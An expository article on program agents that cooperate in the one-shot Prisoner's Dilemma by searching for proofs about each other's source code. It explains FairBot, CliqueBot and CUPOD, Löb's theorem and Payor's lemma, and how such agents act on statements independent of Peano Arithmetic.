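# Agents that cooperate by proof search, and what they do with statements that cannot be proved

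## What does it mean for a program to cooperate on the strength of a proof?

Proof-based cooperation is a way for computer programs to cooperate in a game they play only once. Each program receives the other's source code before it moves, searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The method belongs to the study of program games, which some researchers call open-source game theory, and draws on game theory and mathematical logic. The game theory mostly fits in one small table, but the logic takes longer to explain because a program may face a statement that its axioms neither prove nor refute, and must still choose a move.

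### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), and neither sees the other's choice first. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses these payoffs, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

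If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have gotten 2 by cooperating. Players who expect to meet again can sometimes sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later, but they can't do this in a one-shot game.

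In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued for cooperating anyway. He reasoned that two completely rational players in the same position will think alike and so choose alike. The only possible outcomes are then (C, C) and (D, D), and (C, C) is better. Howard found the argument "clearly an unusual" one. To avoid the questions it raised about free will and backwards causation, he replaced the players with programs and asked what happens when each program can read the other.

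### Program games

In a program game each player submits a program. A computer runs each program with the other's source code as input, and the two outputs determine the payoffs. Howard credits the economist Ken Binmore with the underlying idea, a game between players who wear the code numbers of their own programs on their foreheads. (Binmore himself thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.) The two simplest programs ignore their input X altogether:

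```
CooperateBot(X):
    return C

DefectBot(X):
    return D
```

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the solution concept. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the moves are programs. Every program has to halt with an answer. Tennenholtz guaranteed this by using a small language without loops, and Howard by limiting the number of steps.

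One might expect the dominance argument to apply here as well, with DefectBot as the best submission against anything. It doesn't. The argument compares Row's two actions while Column's *action* stays fixed. In a program game it is Column's *program* that stays fixed, and that program may respond differently to different texts. The standard example is a program now known as CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(X):
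    if X = the source code of CliqueBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

When two copies of CliqueBot play each other, their texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ and the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets 1 or 0. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of a game in which defection was dominant. Howard describes a tournament in which five copies of CliqueBot (he called it MIRROR) and five programs that always defect each play every other entrant once. A defector scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot scores 2 in each of its four games against its copies and 1 in each of the other five, for a total of 13. As his paper went to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had independently found the same result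 in an unpublished 1984 article.

This makes cooperation a stable outcome, but not the only one. Two DefectBots are also in program equilibrium, since a player who switches still faces a defector. Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can come from a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of strategies, possibly randomised, produces it and each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. In the table above, that minimum is 1. Mutual defection therefore qualifies, and so does a pair of programs in which one always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1 and 2.5.

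A more practical weakness of CliqueBot is that it compares texts, so changing a single comment prevents cooperation. Howard pointed out that anyone can add a few spaces to a self-recognising program and obtain a second self-recognising program, which defects against the first. Programs that differ only in formatting can therefore split into cliques that defect against each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for this reason. A designer could supply a list of acceptable partners, or follow Howard's suggestion and have the program compare only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma. With either repair, people must still decide in advance which texts count. A better program would work out for itself whether an unfamiliar opponent will cooperate, without becoming easy to exploit.

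### Why simulation does not settle it

Running a program is the obvious way to find out what it will do, but two programs that try this on each other may never finish. Suppose a program called SimBot simulates its opponent on SimBot's own source code, then copies the opponent's move. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, as intended. Against a second SimBot, it never produces a move, because it has to simulate the second SimBot simulating the first, and so on without end.

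A time limit makes the programs halt but does not make them cooperate. Suppose each program simulates N steps of its opponent and defects if the opponent has not finished by then. A program that spends N steps on simulation needs more than N steps in total, so two such programs always time out on each other, and both defect. A program with a larger N can forecast one with a smaller N. Howard noted that this gives an endless hierarchy with no program at the top, and it gives equals no means of forecasting one another. (Some randomised programs do escape the regress.)

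A proof can replace the simulation. We can be sure that DefectBot defects without running it, because its one line of code defects on every input. In general, a proof is a finite text that can establish what a program does without retracing each step of its computation.

### Formal systems and Peano Arithmetic

A program can search for proofs only if "proof" has an exact meaning. A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and a set of rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a machine can always check whether a list is a proof. In practice, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) puts a theory of program games into Lean 4, a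 language whose software verifies every step.

A proof checker is enough to build a crude proof searcher. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) has its programs go through all strings of symbols in alphabetical order and check each one. This is too slow to be practical, but it eventually finds a proof if one exists.

The most common system in this literature is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms describe zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number.

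PA is a theory of numbers and has no vocabulary for programs or proofs, but Kurt Gödel's numbering method lets PA express statements about them indirectly. The method assigns a number to each symbol, then uses elementary number theory to encode a sequence of numbers as a single number. Every formula then has a code number, and so does every proof, since a proof is a sequence of formulas. Converting between text and code number is mechanical, and "the number x codes a proof of the formula with code y" becomes an arithmetical relation between x and y. A computation is also a finite sequence of steps, so the same method gives an arithmetical sentence for "program X outputs C when its input is the source code of Y", usually abbreviated X(Y) = C.

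For any sentence p, □p expresses that p is provable, using the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of p". Levine stresses that □p is easily confused with "PA proves p", which is a claim that a mathematician makes about PA from the outside, whereas □p is itself a sentence of PA and can appear as a line in a PA proof. If PA proves p, then PA also proves □p, because it can verify that a particular number codes the proof. If p has no proof, PA can confirm for any given number that it does not code one, but it does not follow that PA can prove the general statement that *no* number does.

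### What PA leaves open

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation can't both be true, but a consistent system may not be sound, as an example below shows. A sentence is independent of a system if the system proves neither it nor its negation.

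Gödel's two incompleteness theorems apply to every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. The first is that some sentence in the system's language is independent of the system. The second is that the system does not prove its own consistency.

The arithmetical sentence Con(PA), which expresses PA's consistency, is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is an absurdity such as 0 = 1. It means that no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove Con(PA). If PA is sound, it does not prove the negation of Con(PA) either, because that negation is false. Nearly all mathematicians take PA to be sound, and on that assumption Con(PA) is true but independent of PA.

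Independence is always relative to a system. If Con(PA) is added to PA as an axiom, the stronger system proves Con(PA) in one line, but it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA instead also gives a consistent system, because PA does not prove Con(PA). That system is unsound, however, because its new axiom is false.

Logicians often call an independent sentence "undecidable", but the word has a second meaning in computer science, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the two. In the logical sense, it describes a single sentence relative to a particular system. In the computational sense, it describes a problem with infinitely many instances for which no program gives the right answer every time, such as deciding whether PA proves an arbitrary sentence. A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in the computational sense,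 because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. So although Con(PA) is independent of PA, it is not an uncomputable problem. Below, "independent" refers to the logical sense and "uncomputable" to the computational one.

### FairBot

The basic proof-searching agent comes from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They call it FairBot:

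```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot returns C on every input. It defects against DefectBot because PA proves that DefectBot defects, and a consistent system cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates. Comments and formatting no longer matter. A CooperateBot with fifty lines of comments still provably returns C, whereas CliqueBot would have defected against both versions.

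FairBot is also unexploitable, which means that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and it defects by default when no such proof exists. This guarantee assumes that PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true.

If the code above were run as a program and no proof existed, FairBot would search through infinitely many strings and never reach its last line. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic, so that X cooperates with Y if the sentence X(Y) is true of the natural numbers, whether or not any machine could work that out. A version of FairBot that limits the length of the proofs it examines is a program that always halts.

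The definitions of FairBot and CliqueBot each refer to the program being defined. A program can't do this by quoting its own full text, since the quotation would have to contain another copy, and so on. Instead, it can store part of its text and use that part twice, as Howard's self-recognising program in BASIC does. The program consists of eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines of data that repeat those instructions word for word behind the label DATA, and a closing END. The instructions compare the stored lines with the first half of the opponent's program, then put DATA in front of each stored line and compare the result with the second half. This lets the program check its opponent against its own entire text while storing a copy of only half of it.

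Programmers call this technique quining. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that it works for computable functions in general, so a designer may write "my own source code" in a program. Arithmetic has a counterpart, the diagonal lemma, which states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that PA proves that D is equivalent to A applied to D's code number. Barasz and colleagues use this lemma to turn FairBot's self-referential description into a formula of PA.

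The remaining case is FairBot against itself. Each copy cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other copy cooperates. If such a proof exists, both copies find it and cooperate, as the proof concluded. If no proof exists, both searches fail and both copies defect, and PA has proved nothing false. Both outcomes seem to fit the definition, but only one can occur, because PA's axioms are fixed and a proof either exists or does not.

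The second story seems more intuitive. To prove that its opponent cooperates, a FairBot apparently has to prove that the opponent finds a proof of the FairBot's own cooperation, which depends on a further proof, much as with the two SimBots. At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what FairBots with a limit on proof length would do. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. The answer depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

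## Why do two programs that each wait for a proof cooperate?

Löb's theorem concerns sentences of the form □p → p, which mean "if PA proves p, then p is true". Löb showed that whenever PA proves □p → p, it also proves p. The same holds for any formal system that contains PA.

Löb's theorem is surprising because it says that PA proves □p → p only when it proves p, although anyone who trusts PA accepts □p → p for every p, even a false one. For example, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is true because PA doesn't prove 0 = 1. Levine points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where p is the absurdity ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing Con(PA), so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

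Read this way, the theorem limits how far a system can prove its own soundness. But a program's designer can also use it, by writing source code that makes □p → p provable for a sentence p about the program's own behaviour. PA then proves p without any separate argument for it.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof relies on three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. They hold for all sentences a and b.

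- Necessitation: if PA proves a, then PA proves □a.
- Distribution: PA proves □(a → b) → (□a → □b). Given a proof of an implication and a proof of its premise, one can join them and add a line to get a proof of the conclusion.
- Internal necessitation: PA proves □a → □□a. This is necessitation written as a sentence of PA.

None of these conditions gives a → □a. A true sentence may have no proof, as Con(PA) shows.

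The proof also uses a sentence that refers to itself. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence Ψ for which PA proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p), where the double arrow means "if and only if". In words, Ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then p". PA proves every line below, given the theorem's assumption that it proves line 8.

| | PA proves | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ → (□Ψ → p) | definition of Ψ | If Ψ is true, then p follows from Ψ's being provable. |
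| 2 | □(Ψ → (□Ψ → p)) | necessitation on 1 | Line 1 is provable. |
| 3 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → p) | distribution on 2 | If Ψ is provable, so is "if Ψ is provable, then p". |
| 4 | □(□Ψ → p) → (□□Ψ → □p) | distribution | If that implication and its premise are both provable, so is p. |
| 5 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □p) | 3 and 4 | If Ψ is provable, and provably so, then p is provable. |
| 6 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | internal necessitation | If Ψ is provable, then it is provably so. |
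| 7 | □Ψ → □p | 5 and 6 | If Ψ is provable, so is p. |
| 8 | □p → p | assumption | If p is provable, it is true. |
| 9 | □Ψ → p | 7 and 8 | If Ψ is provable, then p. |
| 10 | Ψ | 9 and definition of Ψ | Line 9 is just what Ψ expresses, so Ψ is true. |
| 11 | □Ψ | necessitation on 10 | Ψ is provable, since line 10 is the end of a proof of it. |
| 12 | p | 9 and 11 | Therefore p. |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any p at all, and the assumption comes in only at line 8. The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which starts from "if this sentence is true, then p" and appears to prove any p whatsoever. With truth in place of provability, the counterpart of line 8 would be "if p is true, then p", which needs no assumption. PA escapes the paradox because arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability, but then line 8 is a real condition, and most false sentences one might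 try for p don't meet it. (If PA is sound, none do.)

### FairBot against FairBot

Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". When FairBot plays against another FairBot, it tries to prove p and cooperates if it finds a proof, so if PA proves p, then p is true. PA can verify this implication from the source code, which means that PA proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves p, so both copies find a proof of p and cooperate.

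Since FairBot cooperates *only* if it finds a proof, PA proves p ↔ □p, which means that p is equivalent to the claim that p is provable. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether sentences of this kind are provable, and Löb answered him in a 1955 paper, decades before anyone applied the result to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Barasz and colleagues call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two agents here are the same, since one sentence then describes both players' actions. They also give a proof for two separate implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, and credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁", and write ∧ for "and". PA proves each of the following:

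1. □A → B and □B → A. Each agent cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). If PA proves that both cooperate, it proves it of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By line 2, a proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each agent, and by line 1 each of those proofs makes the other agent cooperate.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

Neither half of line 1 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, because a proof about one agent leads to an action by the *other*. The theorem applies only when the argument treats the two actions together. The argument doesn't require the agents to have similar code or either agent to recognise the other as a relative, and it doesn't use the conditions under which FairBot₂ defects. It works for any opponent, provided PA can verify that the opponent cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates with it. CooperateBot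 meets this condition trivially.

### Why the programs do not wait forever

Critch and colleagues describe three reasons people expect the proof search to fail. The most common is that each proof would depend on another, in an endless regress. They compare this to a stack overflow, the error a program produces when it calls itself too many times. A proof that depended on such a regress would be infinitely long, so it would not be a proof.

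SimBot does get stuck in this way, because it runs its opponent. FairBot only checks whether texts are proofs, so its search doesn't depend on how far the opponent has got with its own. The proof it is looking for exists before either program starts. That proof treats the opponent's whole search as one condition, □A, instead of reproducing it step by step, and uses only the fact that the opponent cooperates if □A holds. Löb's argument replaces the endless nested claims about proofs that the regress would need with one sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself.

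Mutual defection is impossible, although it can look as consistent as cooperation. The sentence p has to satisfy p ↔ □p. The true sentence 0 = 0 satisfies this condition because it is provable, and the false sentence 0 = 1 also satisfies it because it is unprovable (if PA is consistent). PA can verify the equivalence for 0 = 0 but not for 0 = 1, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA can also verify the equivalence for p, because it follows from FairBot's source code. *A primer on provability logic* states the general result: if PA verifies that two sentences both satisfy a condition like this one, in which the sentence occurs only inside a □, then PA proves the two sentences equivalent. So p is equivalent to 0 = 0, and both programs cooperate.

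People also try to work upwards from smaller proof budgets, as one might solve a repeated game by starting from the last round. Critch and colleagues point out that this fails because a FairBot with budget k asks what an opponent with budget k does, and the answer for smaller budgets has no bearing on it. (Their theorems are about agents with such limits and use a version of Löb's theorem that Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved for proofs of limited length.)

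Critch and colleagues admit that the standard proof may leave readers unsatisfied, because Ψ has no obvious meaning in terms of the agents. They conjecture that a proof could avoid Ψ by referring to itself as a whole. It would begin "this proof is a proof of C", conclude □C, apply the assumption □C → C and arrive at C. They also draft a "cooperative affidavit", a document of this kind for human institutions. In it, two organisations that have inspected each other's policies declare that the document is a prediction that both will cooperate, that members of both can read it, and that each organisation's policy is to cooperate once it concludes that the other will. If the organisations really have such policies, reading the affidavit is enough to trigger those policies, even though it isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

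### Why the result is cooperation

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though FairBot defects by default, because the outcome depends on which action a proof triggers. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues call the "positive criterion for action". When two FairBots play each other, a proof that they cooperate therefore causes them to cooperate.

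A proof of defection has no such effect on FairBot. Suppose PA proved that FairBot defects against itself. FairBot would still cooperate if PA also proved that it cooperates, which could happen only if PA were inconsistent. To conclude that FairBot defects, PA would have to rule out a proof of cooperation, which means proving its own consistency. PA therefore can't prove "if there is a proof that FairBot defects, then FairBot defects", so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to defection.

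Reversing the trigger reverses the result. Critch and colleagues define an agent called CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Without a limit on proof length, it looks like this:

```
CUPOD(X):
    if PA proves "X(CUPOD) = D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, although many readers expected CUPOD to achieve mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot. CUPOD seems the friendlier of the two agents because it defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so if PA is sound, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. To see why the two copies defect, let q be "CUPOD defects against CUPOD". If PA proves q, CUPOD defects, so PA proves □q → q, and by Löb's theorem it proves q. Both copies find the proof and defect. Critch and colleagues prove this for CUPOD(k) whenever k is large enough. They conclude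 that an institution about to make its inner workings public should first consider replacing CUPOD-like policies with FairBot-like ones. Two institutions that cooperate only because neither can predict the other may begin to defect once they understand each other better.

The two programs differ only in that C and D are swapped, but Critch and colleagues warned that it isn't quite legitimate to derive one result from the other by symmetry, because the letters aren't swapped inside the proof checker. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* avoids the problem with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. The system adds two constants to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping C and D throughout a proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length, so swapping them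 in both programs swaps them in the outcome. Mutual cooperation between two copies of FairBot_k thus becomes mutual defection between two copies of CUPOD(k), and the same symmetry helps settle what happens when the two kinds of agent meet.

### Different languages and different axioms

Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, because PA only needs to verify line 1 of the two-agent argument, which concerns what the programs do. But if an opponent's code is so tangled that no one can prove how it responds to proofs, FairBot defects against it, even if it would in fact cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe this as rewarding "legible" cooperation.

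The agents may also search for proofs in different formal systems. Suppose FairBot₁ uses a system S₁, FairBot₂ uses S₂, and both systems include the axioms of PA. If PA proves A ∧ B, then S₁ and S₂ prove it too, so both agents find the proofs they need and cooperate. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), where □ still means provability in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. The argument doesn't use any axioms of S₁ or S₂ beyond those of PA.

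According to Barasz and colleagues, the agents must share some system to which Löb's theorem applies. Each agent's own system must prove everything the shared system proves, and the shared system must be able to verify these facts. The agents' remaining axioms may even contradict each other. In their example, a FairBot that uses PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom Con(PA) that PA is consistent, cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA with the negation of Con(PA).

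The second of these agents can be exploited, however. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves 0 = 1 will defect, since PA does not prove this. But PA with the negation of Con(PA) proves that the opponent cooperates, so a FairBot that relies on this system cooperates and gets the lowest payoff. Shared axioms are enough for FairBots to cooperate with each other, but an agent is unexploitable only if its own system proves no false statements about what its opponents do.

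*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) calls cooperation based on Löb's theorem "very fragile" because replacing one trustworthy proof system with another can determine whether the agents cooperate. This criticism is mainly about a more general kind of agent, which looks for provable consequences of each available action and picks the action with the best ones. Two plain FairBots avoid the problem as long as their proof systems have enough in common.

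### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch published a shorter way to prove the same kind of cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor. The lemma is that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) suggests an interpretation that makes the nested boxes easier to follow. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and call the group trustworthy if □x → x, that is, if the group cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will. The lemma then assumes that everyone cooperates if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy. The lemma's proof takes six lines.

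| | PA proves | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | logic alone | A group that cooperates is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distribution on 1 | A group that provably cooperates is provably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption | A provably trustworthy group cooperates. |
| 4 | □x → x | 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation on 4 | It is provably trustworthy. |
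| 6 | x | 3 and 5 | It cooperates. |

This proof has no Ψ, and it doesn't use internal necessitation, which Löb's proof needs at line 6. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) notes that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, where □ need only obey necessitation and distribution. The self-reference has moved from the proof into the agents, whose source code must mention their own cooperation.

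For provability in PA, any conclusion that Payor's lemma gives also follows from Löb's theorem. Line 4 is exactly the assumption of Löb's theorem, so one could stop there and apply the theorem to get x. Payor's lemma makes the full proof shorter. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

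Critch applies the lemma to three agents, each of which may use its own extension of PA. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □_E X mean that all three systems prove X. Each agent cooperates if its system proves □_E E → E, meaning that if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. If all three systems prove this sentence, all three agents cooperate, so □_E(□_E E → E) → E. This has the form the lemma requires, with □_E as the box and E as x, so everyone cooperates.

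For two players, Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), describes an agent that cooperates if it can prove □A → B, where A is its own cooperation and B is its opponent's. In other words, it searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates if A is provable. Against FairBot, □A → B follows directly from FairBot's code, so PA proves it and the agent cooperates. PA can also prove that the agent cooperates, which gives □A, so FairBot cooperates too. Two of Payor's agents also cooperate with each other, by nearly the same steps as in the table.

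If PA is consistent, an agent can't cooperate simply because it has proved that no proof of cooperation exists. Some readers of Critch's post worried that rules of the form □A → B might allow this, because a material implication is true whenever its antecedent, here □A, is false. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof in PA that some sentence is *un*provable would also prove that PA is consistent. Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof if PA is consistent.

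To show that his agent is unexploitable, Payor has it cooperate *only* if it proves □A → B, so that A ↔ □(□A → B). If the agent cooperates, then □(□A → B) holds. By internal necessitation, PA can prove that □(□A → B) holds, so it can also prove that the agent cooperates, which gives □A. Applying internal necessitation again gives □□A. Distribution turns □(□A → B) and □□A into □B, so whenever the agent cooperates, there is a proof that its opponent does. Conversely, if PA proves B, it also proves the weaker sentence □A → B, and the agent cooperates. So A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's own rule. With no limit on proof length, Payor's agent and FairBot therefore cooperate under the same condition, although they search for different proofs.

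Payor also describes a group version in which the members hand the checking to a shared process. The process activates if it can prove that everyone would cooperate given a proof of its activation, and each member cooperates if there is a proof that the process activates. This simplifies the logic, but Payor warns that it leaves the group open to manipulation if the checking is unreliable.

He wanted an alternative partly for philosophical reasons. He wanted agents that work out how their actions affect the opponent, see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it, and he thought Löb's argument was a poor model of this. By the end of his post he conceded that the core of his constructions "really does echo Löb's theorem", and he used the same method to give a short new proof of the theorem.

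Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma may not both extend to agents that have degrees of belief instead of proofs. An agent can be very confident that its estimate of p is accurate while thinking p unlikely, so nothing like Löb's theorem holds for probabilities. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) proposes a version of Payor's lemma for this setting, but describes the result as possibly "too good to be true" and asks readers to check the mathematics.

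## What does such an agent do when a statement can be neither proved nor refuted?

The agent takes its default action. FairBot's code checks only whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and returns D if PA does not. It therefore returns D when PA proves that the opponent defects, and also when PA proves nothing either way, even if the opponent does in fact cooperate. Critch and colleagues observe that an agent that has thought about a hypothesis without reaching a conclusion still does something, even if it only delays.

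FairBot's move is determined even when the statement is independent of PA, because the move depends only on whether a PA proof exists. But FairBot may defect against an opponent that cooperates, and PA may be unable to prove which move FairBot makes.

It helps to keep three claims about a sentence p apart, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* recommends:

- PA does not prove p.
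- PA proves ¬p.
- PA proves ¬□p, the sentence expressing that p has no proof.

If PA is sound, a proof of either ¬p or ¬□p guarantees that p has no proof. But p can also lack a proof when PA proves neither of these. FairBot defects whenever the proof it searches for doesn't exist, even without a proof that it doesn't exist.

### Three opponents

**DefectBot.** PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, so the statement that FairBot searches for is refutable and FairBot defects. The independent statement in this match is the one about FairBot's own move. PA proves each of these lines:

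1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot ↔ □(DefectBot cooperates). This is FairBot's definition.
2. DefectBot cooperates ↔ ⊥. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, the claim that it cooperates is equivalent to an absurdity such as 0 = 1.
3. □(DefectBot cooperates) ↔ □⊥. This follows from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot ↔ □⊥, from lines 1 and 3.
5. FairBot defects against DefectBot ↔ ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA).

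"FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore true, but PA can't prove it, because PA can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates", and FairBot would then cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call the point essential because some agents check how their opponent treats DefectBot, and those agents need the stronger system PA+1 to do so.

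ConBot is an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent. Its formula is Con(PA), and it ignores its input. PA is consistent, so ConBot cooperates with everyone. But PA doesn't prove that ConBot cooperates, so FairBot defects. With the payoffs used earlier, FairBot gets 3 and ConBot gets 0.

ConBot makes the same move as CooperateBot against every opponent, yet FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against ConBot. This is consistent with a theorem of Barasz and colleagues, which shows that FairBot treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, as does every modal agent (an agent whose action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's behaviour, not on the text of the opponent's code). They count two agents as behaviourally equivalent only if PA *proves* that they act alike against each opponent, and PA has no such proof for ConBot and CooperateBot.

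FairBot's defection against ConBot is again equivalent to Con(PA). By definition, FairBot cooperates with ConBot if and only if □Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can prove about itself, □Con(PA) is equivalent to □⊥. PA therefore proves that the two players make opposite moves, but it can't prove which of them cooperates.

**An opponent that no PA+n can settle.** A FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+1 would cooperate with ConBot, since Con(PA) is an axiom of PA+1. But no system in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on can deal with every opponent. Barasz and colleagues point out that it is easy to write agents whose moves are independent of every PA+n. Their example uses PA+ω, which combines the axioms of all the PA+n. Let TowerBot be an agent that cooperates if and only if PA+ω is consistent.

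If PA is sound, TowerBot cooperates. Con(PA) is then true, so PA+1 is also sound, and repeating this argument shows that every PA+n is sound. PA+ω is therefore consistent, because any proof of a contradiction in it would use only finitely many axioms and so would be a proof in some PA+n.

No PA+n proves that TowerBot cooperates, however. If one did, PA+ω would contain the same proof, because it includes all the axioms of PA+n, and so would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem. Since each PA+n is sound, none of them proves that TowerBot defects either. A FairBot therefore defects against TowerBot whichever n its designer picks. The designer could add the consistency of PA+ω as a further axiom, but the theorem also applies to the enlarged system, and someone could write a new opponent whose cooperation depends on that system's consistency. Barasz and colleagues aren't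 troubled by this, because the agents they care about don't depend on such sentences.

### Why PA can prove cooperation but not defection

The match with DefectBot suggests that independence matters for more than contrived opponents like ConBot and TowerBot, and the argument behind it applies to every opponent.

Let X be any opponent and let q be "X cooperates with FairBot". By definition, FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □q.

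Suppose FairBot cooperates. Then PA proves q, so by necessitation it also proves □q, and with it the statement that FairBot cooperates.

To prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove ¬□q, where q is the statement that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. PA proves □⊥ → □q whatever q is, so a proof of ¬□q would also yield a proof of Con(PA), which is impossible if PA is consistent. So PA never proves that FairBot defects, no matter who the opponent is.

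If PA is sound, it can't refute a true statement, so whenever FairBot defects, the statement "FairBot defects" is independent of PA. This is true even if the opponent's code is a single line.

CUPOD, which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, has the reverse property. PA proves every defection by CUPOD and never proves that CUPOD cooperates. These two facts settle what happens when FairBot plays CUPOD, with no limit on proof length for either:

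1. FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates. PA never proves this, so FairBot defects.
2. CUPOD searches for a proof that FairBot defects. PA never proves this, so CUPOD cooperates.

Each agent searches for a proof of a statement that is true but independent of PA. Neither finds one, so each takes its default action. FairBot defects and gets 3, and CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for the versions with a proof budget k, when k is large, and listed it as an open problem. They thought a solution would have to show both that one agent's search runs out and that the other agent can't prove that it does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* gives a proof that avoids analysing either search. Each program is the other with C and D swapped, and the paper's proof system treats C and D symmetrically, so the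 two programs must make opposite moves. If FairBot_k cooperated, it would be cooperating with a defector, which soundness rules out. FairBot_k therefore defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates, for every k.

### What happens if an added axiom is false?

When a statement can be neither proved nor refuted, a natural response is to add an axiom. With Con(PA) as an axiom, a FairBot can prove that ConBot cooperates. Adding the negation of Con(PA) instead settles the same question wrongly, which is why the FairBot with that axiom, described earlier, can be exploited.

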